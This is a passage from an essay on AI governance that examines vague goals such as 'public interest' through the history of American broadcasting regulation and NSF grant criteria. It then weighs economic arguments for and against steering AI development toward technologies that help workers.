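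Rival meanings are harder to resolve, because people can agree on every fact of a case and still reach opposite conclusions. The New Delhi summit declaration calls for AI's benefits to be "shared". Suppose a company gives a basic AI tutor to every child in the world and sells a much better one to wealthy families. Every child learns more, but the gap between rich and poor children widens. The company has shared the benefits if sharing means that everyone gets something, but it has moved the world further from the goal if sharing means that people get similar amounts. More examples wouldn't settle which meaning applies, because someone has to choose one.

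Some policy goals have no test of failure, meaning that no result would count as missing them. President Trump's Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, commits the United States to AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing", along with competitiveness and national security. The order includes no measure of flourishing and sets no date for checking it. If Americans in 2030 were richer and lonelier, supporters could point to incomes and critics to loneliness, and nothing in the order would settle the disagreement. Even a precise definition of flourishing would not ensure that the government measured it.

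Without a test for what counts as a benefit, a claimed benefit can be treated as outweighing any harm. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* describes Senate hearings in which speakers treated AI's potential benefits as categorically more important than its present harms. In Europe, the AI Act has no mechanism for assessing societal benefits alongside risks, according to *Deciding how to respond* (2025). The European Commission's impact assessment for the Act listed six policy problems. Only one concerned failing to make the most of AI for society, and the Commission described it in terms of global competitiveness.

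### What American state committees wrote

When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined the field in *Regulating AI*, 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. The researchers read all 18 reports and found each of the three defects. Colorado's task force had trouble with borderline cases and asked for a more specific definition of the "consequential decisions" that the state's AI law covered. New Jersey's wanted AI to benefit "all segments of society", which can be read in the same two ways as the New Delhi declaration. Oklahoma's wanted public oversight to confirm that AI "serves the public interest", but the passage the researchers quote does not specify what finding would show that AI fails to do so.

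Some reports did not define AI. Arkansas's report recommended "legal protections against misuse of AI" without explaining what counted as misuse, and Georgia's urged legislators to keep updating state law without saying which laws. The researchers link this imprecision to how many recommendations called for more data, more deliberation or another committee.

They also scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, giving 0 for no discussion, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. With 18 reports, the maximum score for benefits or risks in an area was 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture. The reports also tended to treat what AI can do as if it were already a benefit. This may be partly because of who the committees heard from. Of the 35 outside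 participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

These reports are early advice, not statutes, and a legislature can reasonably study a technology before defining its terms. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as substance. But legislators will draw on these documents when they write laws, so it helps to know what happened when Congress put a similar phrase into a statute and left it there.

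### The public interest in American broadcasting

Since 1927, federal regulators in the United States have allowed a radio or television station to operate only if they find that it will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase Congress has never defined.

The problem was radio interference. Broadband Breakfast's *'Public Interest, Convenience, and Necessity'* recounts that a federal court and the Justice Department concluded in 1926 that the Commerce Department could not assign frequencies. Roughly 200 stations went on the air in the following months, and 732 were competing for about 90 frequencies by March 1927. The wording came from railway law, under which regulators issued certificates of "public convenience and necessity" to companies that could show a need for a new line. Newton Minow, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the 1960s, recalled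 hearing from the senator in charge of the bill that a young railway lawyer had suggested the phrase when the drafters got stuck. The story is secondhand, but it would explain why the words fit radio so loosely, since it is harder to judge whether a town needs another dance band programme than whether a valley lacks a railway.

Regulators worked out what the phrase meant by deciding cases. In 1930 they refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who transplanted goat glands into patients. He also diagnosed listeners on the air and prescribed medicines sold through a pharmacy association he controlled. In 1931 they refused to renew the licence of a Los Angeles church station whose pastor, Robert Shuler, used it to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials. An appeals court upheld both decisions. The law was written mainly to stop stations from interfering with each other's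 signals, but within four years officials had used it to take a man off the air for what he said.

NBC and CBS challenged the standard after the FCC limited their contractual control over local stations. They argued that the phrase was so vague that Congress had given away its power to make law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1943 in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that more people wanted frequencies than could have them, so someone had to choose, and Congress couldn't do it case by case. Technical tests were not enough because, if a town has room for two stations, they give no reason to refuse one well-financed, competent man who wants to run both and broadcast the same programmes on each. Frankfurter found a reason in the statute's purpose, "the larger and more effective use of radio". He also thought a detailed list of powers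 would have frozen the law while the industry was changing quickly. But he said the commission could not choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented. He accepted that the government had to ration frequencies, but thought power over the networks' business was too important to infer from a general phrase. He wrote that events in Europe had shown that radio could become "a weapon of authority and misrepresentation".

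In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase disputed the argument that the government must choose who gets radio frequencies because they are scarce. Land and paper are scarce too, he pointed out, and governments don't allocate them by judging which applicant would best serve the public. If Congress defined rights to frequencies and sold them, the price would decide who got them, and interference would become a dispute between owners, like trespass. He thought the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept the phrase "public interest" from acquiring a definite meaning.

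Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reassessed this history and gave more weight to politics. Lawmakers in the 1920s feared that a few companies would control what the public heard, which an auction would not prevent. Hazlett, in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, points instead to the regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters. Congress first allowed the FCC to auction licences in 1993, but excluded radio and television. The two explanations are compatible, since officials who try to prevent a few companies from dominating the airwaves also gain influence themselves.

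Later FCC chairmen interpreted "the public interest" in opposite ways. Minow told broadcasters in 1961 that it was more than what interests the public, and that they owed their audiences news and children's programmes even if entertainment drew more viewers. Mark Fowler, President Reagan's chairman, thought viewers' choices showed what was in the public interest. From 1949 to 1987 the FCC used the standard to require stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. It then repealed this policy, called the Fairness Doctrine, although the wording of the standard had not changed.

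### The dispute over ABC

The standard has recently allowed officials to put pressure on particular broadcasters. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns the CBS network, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. No rule required one, as Broadband Breakfast's *From the Fairness Doctrine to a Network Sale* points out. That September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back six days later.

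In April 2026, the day after President Trump criticised another of Kimmel's jokes, the FCC ordered ABC to apply early to renew the licences of its eight stations, which were not due for renewal until 2028 at the earliest. The agency said it was investigating possible employment discrimination. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) reports Carr's general argument that broadcasters must operate in the public interest in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars. In September he suggested that the same duty might justify guidance against airing "fake polls", according to TV Technology's *FCC May Ramp Up Regulation of How Broadcasters Cover Polls*. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, replied that polls are sometimes wrong and that the FCC would need clear evidence of intent to mislead.

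On 25 November, seven months after the FCC began its early review of ABC's licenses, Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked it. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that she found ABC likely to prove retaliation for its speech. The FCC called the ruling wrong and expects to win. She relied on the First Amendment, not on the meaning of "public interest", so ABC's protection came from outside that standard.

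Critics disagree about the remedy. Gomez wants a defined standard (Coats, 2026, *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC*), while an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute considers the whole framework obsolete and unconstitutional (Coats, 2026, *FCC Public Interest Power Is a Constitutional Relic*). A definition would help only so far, because officials who want to punish a broadcaster can use a precise rule too. The FCC has also pressed ABC's talk show *The View* over the equal-time rule, a much more specific requirement that stations give rival candidates equal airtime, although the agency had classed the show as exempt news in 2002. Still, a precise rule gives the broadcaster something definite to argue from.

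Short studied how four agencies applied public interest standards to railways, power companies, water rights and, in the FCC's case, mergers, from the early twentieth century to the early twenty-first. The agencies mostly defined the term openly and kept to their definitions, and changes usually followed a new statute or court ruling. This counts against Coase's claim that such phrases never acquire a meaning, although he was writing about the award of licences. But the definitions were mostly economic. Agencies rarely considered community values unless a statute required it, and even then those values were rarely decisive. This record suggests that if a law told an agency to make AI "benefit society", the phrase might come to mean lower prices and higher output within a few decades, even though no legislator had voted for that reading.

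### Judging the "broader impacts" of research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research, has used a criterion closer to "benefits society". From 1997 it asked reviewers to judge each proposal by its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", which it later defined as the potential to benefit society and contribute to desired societal outcomes. In 2010 Congress listed eight goals for the criterion, including economic competitiveness, national security, public scientific literacy and more women and minorities in science. A chemist could satisfy it with a better battery or a summer school for teachers, and the list gives reviewers no way to compare the two.

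Reviewers and applicants struggled with the NSF's criterion on benefits to society. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies, told the NSF in 2001 to make it clearer. In 2009 the researcher Melanie Roberts analysed summaries of funded projects and found that scientists who promised benefits to society were no more likely than others to plan to get their results to people who could use them. A 2013 survey by Britt Holbrook and Steven Hrotic suggested that scientists resisted judging social impact because they didn't want to do it rather than because they felt unable to.

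None of these studies directly measures how often two reviewers agree about a project's benefit to society. The best comparison is a 1981 experiment on scientific quality, in which Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 NSF proposals to a second set of reviewers. About a quarter of the funding decisions would have changed. Experts often disagree even about work in their own field, so the vagueness of social benefit can't explain all of the inconsistency. But they are unlikely to agree more about benefits outside their field.

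The criterion has also proved easy to redirect. For years, recruiting students from under-represented groups was a standard way of meeting it. In April 2025 the NSF announced that such efforts must not favour some groups over others, although greater participation by women and minorities was still on Congress's list. It also began cancelling hundreds of grants that no longer matched its priorities.

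### Four theories of the public interest

Political theorists have tried to work out whether "the public interest" has a meaning that could guide officials. In 1960 the political scientist Glendon Schubert reviewed a generation of theories and concluded that the concept made no operational sense, because an official could not use any of them to decide what to do. Others thought he had given up too early. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held sorted the theories into three families, which define the public interest as a preponderance of individual interests, as interests people have in common, or as a single good valid for everyone. A fourth family defines it in terms of fair procedures.

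Suppose a state wants an AI system to handle 100,000 unemployment claims. The system would pay claimants a few days sooner, which is worth $20 to each, but it would wrongly refuse 500 people, who would lose $3,000 each.

On the first theory, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the public interest is the sum of private interests. The gains of $2 million exceed the losses of $1.5 million, so the state should use the system. This is the reasoning behind cost-benefit analysis, and it has the same weaknesses as the compensation test.

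The philosopher Brian Barry argued in the 1960s that the public interest consists of the interests people share as members of the public. He would ask whether the system is good for people as claimants, before anyone knows who will be unlucky. If the errors fall at random, each claimant gains $20 and faces a 1 in 200 chance of losing $3,000, an average loss of $15. Claimants who are not too cautious then share an interest in the system. But if all 500 errors fall among 5,000 people with foreign names, each of them faces an average loss of $300 and the shared interest disappears. Adding up gains and losses would miss this difference, because the total is the same. However, Barry's theory doesn't settle cases where people have no relevant interest in common, and large technological changes often have that effect.

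A third view, found in Plato and in the natural law tradition, is that the public interest is what is really good for people, whether or not they want it. Its supporters might hold that someone who has lost her job deserves a hearing from another person, even if most claimants would rather have the money sooner. Minow took this view of television. The theory can explain how a whole public might be mistaken, but it requires someone to know what is really good, and Short's agencies showed little interest in making that judgment.

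On procedural theories, whether a decision is in the public interest depends on how the state made it: whether claimants had a say, officials gave public reasons, and people can appeal. The public policy scholar Barry Bozeman describes pursuing the public interest as using "open minds and sound, fair procedures" to approach an ideal that becomes clearer along the way. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) applies this approach to AI by asking whether a project has a public justification, serves equality, involves the people it affects, has technical safeguards and lets outsiders check its results. It does not claim that passing these tests proves a project is in the public interest. A well-run consultation can still lead officials to approve a bad system, although a right of appeal might reveal its errors sooner.

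Schubert was right that the phrase alone doesn't produce decisions, because officials who hold different theories can decide the same case differently. But he underrated what it rules out. None of the four theories allows an official to treat her own party's advantage as the public's, so a regulator who punishes a station for mocking the president can't justify it under any of them.

### When open-ended aims work and when they fail

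The best argument for vague aims is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about the reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and argues that diverse societies depend on them. Drafters of a constitution may all endorse free speech even though they would disagree about libel. The governments at New Delhi would not have agreed on a declaration if they had insisted on a common theory of benefit.

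Frankfurter's argument about change is equally strong. Legislators in 1927 could not have listed the duties of television stations, and a 2015 list of beneficial and harmful AI would probably have missed chatbots that people treat as friends. Theorists whom Short reviews add that an official who must justify a decision as serving the public can't simply cite her own preferences, and may consider people who have no lobbyist. Her reasons also give courts and opponents something to examine.

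The argument from agreement depends on someone filling in the meaning later. Broadcasting regulators did this because they had to decide on every licence, and their decisions accumulated into rules that people could predict or contest. A voluntary summit declaration requires no such decisions, so its wording may be just as vague in ten years. A company that writes its own public aim and judges its own success is in a similar position, even if the aim is in its charter, as the law requires for a public benefit corporation.

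Agreeing on the phrase also does little good if each side accepts it because it expects to be the one interpreting it. The dispute then starts when one side takes office, as happened with NSF grants.

The argument from change depends on officials learning from mistakes before the mistakes do much damage. In 1941 the FCC expected to revisit its network rules after giving them a fair trial, and a bad contract rule is easy to repeal. If an AI system weakens people's skills or friendships over many years, regulators have much less chance to correct their mistakes. For harms like these, lawmakers can leave the ultimate aim open but specify some results that would count as failure.

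Flexibility is most dangerous when an official can impose heavy costs before anyone reviews the decision. AliKhan found that the early review itself could frighten a broadcaster of ordinary firmness by putting the licences at risk. The FCC is nevertheless about to rely more on the standard. On 17 December 2026 it is due to vote on replacing fixed limits on station ownership with baselines that it could waive in the public interest, according to TV Technology's *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions*. The draft order argues reasonably that streaming has changed the market and that larger owners might keep local newsrooms open, though opponents dispute this. But any company that wanted a third full-power television station in one market would need permission from the commission that called in ABC's licences.

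## Could a government know which kinds of AI to encourage?

A regulator with a clear definition of benefit and no wish to abuse its power might still not know which technologies to encourage. Steering technology means using taxes, subsidies, research funding or rules to influence which kinds companies develop. Most of the argument about steering AI concerns jobs and wages. Several prominent opponents of steering also want higher wages and less inequality, and disagree with supporters mainly about how much a government can know.

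### Why companies may develop the wrong technology

Companies develop the technologies they expect to profit from, which aren't always the most valuable to society. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, built a simple model of this difference in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He traces it partly to markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it.

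Suppose a drug company can afford only one of two research projects. A patented pill would be worth $60 million to patients, and the company would keep $40 million of that. A method of prevention would be worth $100 million, but rivals could copy it, so the company would keep only $10 million. It will choose the pill, and society will be $40 million worse off than if the company had chosen prevention. Externalities have a similar effect, because a company that improves drilling equipment profits from the extra oil but doesn't pay for the climate damage.

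Acemoglu took estimates from several studies, added rough figures for markups and externalities, and concluded that the distortions could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy. He calls the evidence suggestive, and it is no more reliable than those rough figures.

Companies may also choose a technology because it weakens their workers' bargaining position. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows that a firm can gain by making workers easier to replace even if it then produces less. Suppose a workshop earns $100 an hour and pays $60 to specialists it can't replace. A new system cuts earnings to $90 but lets anyone do the work for $40. The owner's share rises from $40 to $50, so she adopts the system even though the workshop produces $10 less an hour. Conveyor belts and the standard procedures of fast food kitchens may have spread partly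 for this reason.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. They add that the American tax code puts a heavier burden on hiring people than on buying software to replace them. Large AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups tend to make what those companies will buy. They also think fashion matters, because computer scientists have long treated building machines that outdo people at everything as the field's highest goal, and money and talent have followed.

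The claims about business models and fashion are plausible, but the three economists say that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation. They also mention a simpler explanation, that tools that assist workers may be harder to build or less profitable, but they doubt that it is sufficient.

Acemoglu's historical argument is better supported by measurements. In *Written Testimony* to the United States Senate, Acemoglu (2023) said that automation explains more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980. Automation was also rapid in the three decades after the Second World War, but companies were then creating new tasks for workers as well, and wages rose across the population. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that had not existed in 1940. These figures show that the direction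 of technology matters for wages, but not that companies could have created many more new tasks after 1980. Acemoglu calls that uncertain but suspects they could have, because countries whose institutions favour workers ended up with more worker-friendly technology.

### So-so technologies

When a machine replaces a worker and saves a lot of money, the firm can cut prices, raise other people's pay or expand, and the extra spending creates jobs elsewhere. Economists call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers without saving enough to have this effect. Suppose a cashier costs $20 an hour. She loses her job whether the machine that replaces her costs $5 an hour or $19, but the first frees $15 an hour for other uses and the second only $1. The usual example is the self-checkout kiosk, where customers do part of the cashier's work without pay.

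In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson predicted that much AI would be so-so. They reasoned that people are already good at most of what they do, and that firms lose unwritten knowledge when they automate skilled work. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans replies that reorganising a business around AI is so difficult that companies will do it only where the gains are large, citing programmers whose productivity rose by as much as half. AI's progress since then supports him. However, his argument doesn't cover the workshop above, whose owner has a good reason to adopt a system that lowers output.

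If a so-so machine gains its owners $5 and costs workers $30, even someone who cares only about total dollars should reject it. A productive machine that gains its owners $100 and costs workers $30 is a harder case, because the owners could compensate the workers and still gain $70. As AI improves, more of the debate will be about machines like this.

### Which innovations help workers

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024:

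- One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for training, so mechanics' wages would fall.
- Another advises trained mechanics on difficult faults and fills in their paperwork. They could do harder repairs, but novices would compete with veterans.
- A third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so few existing workers would lose by it.

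Only the spacecraft tool is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates new tasks. Automation does not qualify as good for workers. Technologies that make workers or machines better at their present tasks, or that let less expert people do experts' work, have uncertain effects.

Some worker-friendly tools are already in use. Engineers at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with an AI assistant that drafts recommendations for them to correct, though there are no data on their wages. A delivery app in China gave couriers with impaired hearing a chatbot that makes phone calls for them. Their customer ratings had been lower than other couriers', and the chatbot closed the gap.

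In the latest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) name three properties that make an innovation desirable for workers. It should complement labour, affect goods in which wages make up a large share of the cost, and help workers who are relatively poor. For example, an AI system that diagnoses illness might increase the demand for doctors' advice, while one that handled the whole consultation would reduce it. Korinek's summary for a general audience, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, adds a fourth property, how much more of a good people buy when its price falls.

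The fourth property can reverse the verdict on a tool. Suppose an AI assistant halves both the time an electrician needs to wire a room and the price. If customers then have three times as many rooms wired, the work available to electricians rises by 50%. If they have only 20% more wired, it falls by 40%. The software is the same in both cases, so examining it won't show which will happen.

### Steering compared with redistribution

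Helping workers through technology makes sense only if it is better than choosing the most productive technology and sharing the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz compare these options by imagining a planner who wants to maximise a social welfare function:

*W* = Σ θᵢ *u*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the income of person *i*, *u*ᵢ is the well-being she gets from it and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives her. Total income can't exceed the economy's output, which depends on the technology the planner chooses.

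If the planner can move money between people at no cost, she should choose the technology with the highest output, because that leaves her the most income to divide as she likes. Suppose innovation X gives owners $100 and costs workers $30, while innovation Y gives owners $40 and workers $10. X adds $70 in total and Y adds $50. If the planner chooses X and transfers $40 from owners to workers, the workers gain $10, as they would under Y, and the owners gain $60, which is $20 more than under Y.

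If she can't redistribute any money, each person's income is whatever the market pays for their labour or capital, so the choice of technology determines how income is distributed as well as the total. Suppose a worker's dollar counts four times as much as an owner's, because workers are poorer. X then scores 100 − 4 × 30 = −20 and Y scores 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, so Y is better.

With many technologies to choose from, the planner would keep shifting towards those that favor workers until one more dollar for workers cost owners $4. At that point, the economy would lose $3 for each additional dollar workers gained, and a company left alone would shift back to gain the $3. The planner could prevent this by taxing the more profitable technology by the same amount.

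Real governments fall between these extremes because they can redistribute, but lose something on the way. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more the less efficient the safety net is. In the example, workers need to receive $40 for X to leave them as well off as Y. If only half of each dollar taken from owners reaches workers, owners pay $80 and keep $20, so X is worse for them than Y and no better for workers. The two options are equal when two thirds of each dollar arrives. The rest may be lost to administration or because people work less when taxed. The risk that a legislature never approves the transfer also counts against X.

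By contrast, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that AI can lower the wages of the workers it replaces, but that transfers from workers whose skills it complements can still leave everyone better off. This result relies on a competitive labour market in which people work the same amount whatever they earn, so taxing wages creates no inefficiency. The paper assumes these conditions without showing that they hold.

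### Why the value of steering later falls

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as machines reduce the value of human work, the benefits of steering rise at first, then decline beyond a critical point, where policy should rely more on redistribution.

For example, suppose steering raises a worker's wage by 10%, she also receives a benefit of $10,000 a year, and a dollar counts four times as much for someone with half the income. In the table, a dollar has a weight of 1 for someone with an income of $50,000.

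| Wage | Total income | Gain from steering | Weight of a dollar | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | 2.8 | 5,600 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $500 | 11.1 | 5,600 |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $100 | 20.7 | 2,100 |

As a worker's wage falls from $40,000 to $10,000, a 10% raise adds fewer dollars but helps her more, because she needs each extra dollar more. Below $10,000, the raise is too small to help much, and increasing her benefit would do more. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows when real economies might pass such a point.

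If machines eventually did nearly all valuable work, steering towards higher wages would have little purpose. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, find that as income from machines rises and the value of labour falls, the best policy is to phase out work, starting with people who are less productive and enjoy their jobs less. Korinek and Stiglitz think steering should then aim more at well-being. They explain in a 2021 draft that the market neglects what jobs provide besides pay, such as meaning and company, and that these matter relatively more once people have enough money.

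How long wage-based steering stays worthwhile therefore depends on how fast AI improves. Acemoglu and his co-authors believe that machines able to do everything people can are a long way off, though AI's progress during 2026 has made that belief harder to defend. They also want governments to prepare for several futures. Korinek would steer AI now to gain time, while building institutions that could later pay people an income that doesn't depend on work.

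### The knowledge problem

All of these calculations treat the effects of X and Y as known. The strongest objection to steering is that officials won't know them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument in 1945. He argued that the facts needed to run an economy, such as which machine is idle or which customer would accept a substitute, are scattered among millions of people, and no central authority can collect them in time. For new technology, much of the relevant information does not exist yet.

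In *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea* (Noahpinion, 2023), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines someone in 1870 who knows everything that inventors will introduce or greatly expand over the next fifty years, including cars, telephones and electric light, and has to decide which inventions will raise wages. She can tell that cars will hurt people who look after horses, but not how many people will work in car factories or what they will earn. An economic model doesn't help, because it needs numbers that differ for each technology. By 1970 nearly everyone who wanted work still had it, at far higher wages, and even then economists would have struggled to say which inventions had hurt workers.

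Experts have also made bad predictions about AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. This is only one forecast, which Smith picked because it failed, but Hinton knew the technology better than almost any official could.

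Navigation apps show that it is also difficult to judge particular tools over a few years, which supporters of steering might prefer to judging whole industries over a century. Korinek and Stiglitz cite these apps as technology that helps workers, because people who don't know a city can take driving jobs. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise credits GPS with launching ride-hailing and delivery work. But Acemoglu and his co-authors decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it devalued taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets. The average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, while many more people found work as drivers. Economists who agree on these facts still classify the technology differently, because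 some look at the new drivers and others at the existing ones.

Gans thinks the trouble begins with the definition of "pro-worker". In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people an expert's abilities therefore expands what workers can do while lowering what those abilities are worth. Mass education likewise lowered the value of literacy for the few who could already read, yet people don't generally call schools anti-worker. Acemoglu and his co-authors could reply that they call such technologies mixed, not harmful. That is fair, but most tools are mixed, and an official deciding whether to subsidize one needs a rule for such cases.

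The same software can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and his co-authors describe an AI assistant that helps custodial workers, many of them with disabilities, plan and check their cleaning tasks. They suspect it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers, and they say they can't predict whether employers will eventually use the assistant to control workers. A government that funded such a tool could end up funding surveillance.

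### Inventions nobody foresaw

Discouraging a technology may also prevent later inventions that depend on it. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, still described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers are now used to read barcodes, carry telephone calls and perform surgery. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, uses this example to argue that officials would have to predict how a tool would affect jobs, what inventions it might lead to, and how those inventions would affect jobs. The group doubts that anyone can do this.

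The essay's main historical case is the telephone operator, once one of the most common jobs for American women. In the decades before the Second World War, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches, which the essay calls one of the largest so-so automation shocks in history. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that many operators lost their jobs and were less likely to be working years later, and that those who found other work tended to earn less. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did about as well as those before them, because other employers hired them without wages falling much. The mechanical switches also led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on.

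The essay concludes that the government was right not to stop the switches and that policy should help the workers who lose their jobs. The argument against a ban is persuasive, although digital switches might have arrived by another route. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because young women in the 1930s could turn to employers whose work the switches didn't affect. Workers displaced by AI may find fewer such employers if it changes many occupations at once.

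The operators' experience also fits temporary steering. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) models an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper and older workers in routine jobs can't retrain. In that model, the best policy is to tax robots until those workers retire. Such a tax would slow the change for people who can't adapt but wouldn't block it permanently.

### Capture

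Even officials who knew which AI to encourage might end up encouraging something else because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The Economic Innovation Group expects this in AI because few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, those companies know more than any regulator, and "good for workers" is vague enough for companies to interpret in their own favor.

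Suppose a ministry subsidises AI that it certifies as worker-friendly, and certification requires a study costing $5 million. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford the study, but a start-up with $3 million can't. The large company probably also advised the ministry on the study's design. The subsidy could then strengthen the dominant firms whose power was one of the reasons for steering AI.

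Professions would seek protection too, as well as AI companies. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do work once reserved for doctors, although nurse practitioners can handle much of it. Acemoglu and his co-authors mention this because AI could let nurses do more, and they recommend loosening licensing rules. A policy of protecting the value of expertise would give doctors a new argument for keeping those rules.

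### What governments already influence

Supporters reply that governments can't avoid influencing technology. In 2023 American public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. Federal agencies spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024.

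The Economic Innovation Group accepts that public money helped create the internet and GPS, but argues that steering AI is different because officials who award research grants don't ask how an invention will affect the demand for labour. That is a fair description of grants, but the argument is less convincing for purchasing, where there is no neutral option. A school system that buys AI must choose between software that replaces some teaching and software that helps teachers plan lessons. It can try both in a few dozen schools and compare the results, without predicting wages across the economy.

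The spread of electronic records shows that a government can get a technology adopted, but not that it chose a good one. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest offering prizes for results, so that officials needn't choose a technology in advance. But this would involve many publicly funded failures, which they doubt would be politically acceptable in the United States.

### Pricing a harm instead of picking a product

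AEI and Gans both ask supporters to name the market failure. With pollution the failure was clear, because companies weren't paying for the damage they caused. To set a carbon tax, officials have to estimate the damage done by each tonne of emissions, but they don't have to know whether wind, nuclear power or insulation will be cheapest. Pricing a known harm avoids much of the knowledge problem.

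The tax treatment of labour is the clearest equivalent for AI. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $110. If the government taxes the worker at 25% and the machine at 5%, the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm chooses the machine even though it uses more resources. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $115 and the machine $126.50, so the firm keeps the worker. The government can correct this bias without any forecast about AI. American states already do something similar for layoffs, by charging higher unemployment insurance taxes to employers whose former workers have claimed more benefits.

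This kind of policy can do only part of what supporters of steering want. A tax on software applies equally to a program that assists an electrician and one that replaces her. It also can't easily reflect harms that have no market price, such as a whole profession losing a skill.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest in their 2021 draft that governments could commit to taxing or subsidising an innovation once its effects are clear. They add that inventors may be able to predict those effects even if officials can't. A company that expected to pay the tax later would then have a reason to use what it knows. But someone would still have to separate the innovation's effects from everything else that happened in the meantime, and Smith thinks economists can seldom do that.

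Smith would rather prepare for job losses than predict them. He proposes cash benefits that a government could scale up quickly and a tax on profits that rises automatically if workers' share of national income falls too low. He would also give unions a long-term stake in their companies, because German unions, which have seats on company boards, tend to support automation. Acemoglu and his co-authors also want workers to have a say over technology. Smith's proposals require almost no foresight about AI, but a legislature has to pass them before the losses happen.

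### How accurate officials would have to be

Smith predicts that a panel of experts would only add noise to innovation by rewarding and punishing technologies almost at random. Noise does harm only if the market chooses better than chance. Suppose companies are about to adopt a tool, and officials can push them towards Y instead. The tool is equally likely to be X or a better one that gives owners $100 and workers $30. If transfers are impossible and a worker's dollar counts four times as much as an owner's, the better tool scores 220, Y scores 80 and X scores −20.

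Replacing X with Y therefore gains 100 points, and replacing the better tool by mistake loses 140. Officials who judged both kinds of tool equally well would do more good than harm if they were right more than 58% of the time. If the better tool would also have led to later inventions worth 500 points, they would have to be right 86% of the time. But if nine tools in ten were like X and there were no later inventions to lose, they could replace every tool without assessing any of them and do more good than harm.

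Supporters of steering would have to show that companies often choose technologies like X, or that officials can recognise them. They could test the second claim by asking experts to classify new tools and checking the answers a few years later. So far the evidence is mostly individual examples on each side, such as Hinton's radiologists and the self-checkout kiosk.

Opponents would have to show that compensation reaches the people who lose, since they rely on it to make X acceptable. In the example, the government has to approve the transfer, and two thirds of each dollar has to arrive. Smith's own historical account gives them mixed support. Governments responded to the Second Industrial Revolution with new taxes, welfare states and labour laws, but not until the early twentieth century, decades after the inventions began to spread.

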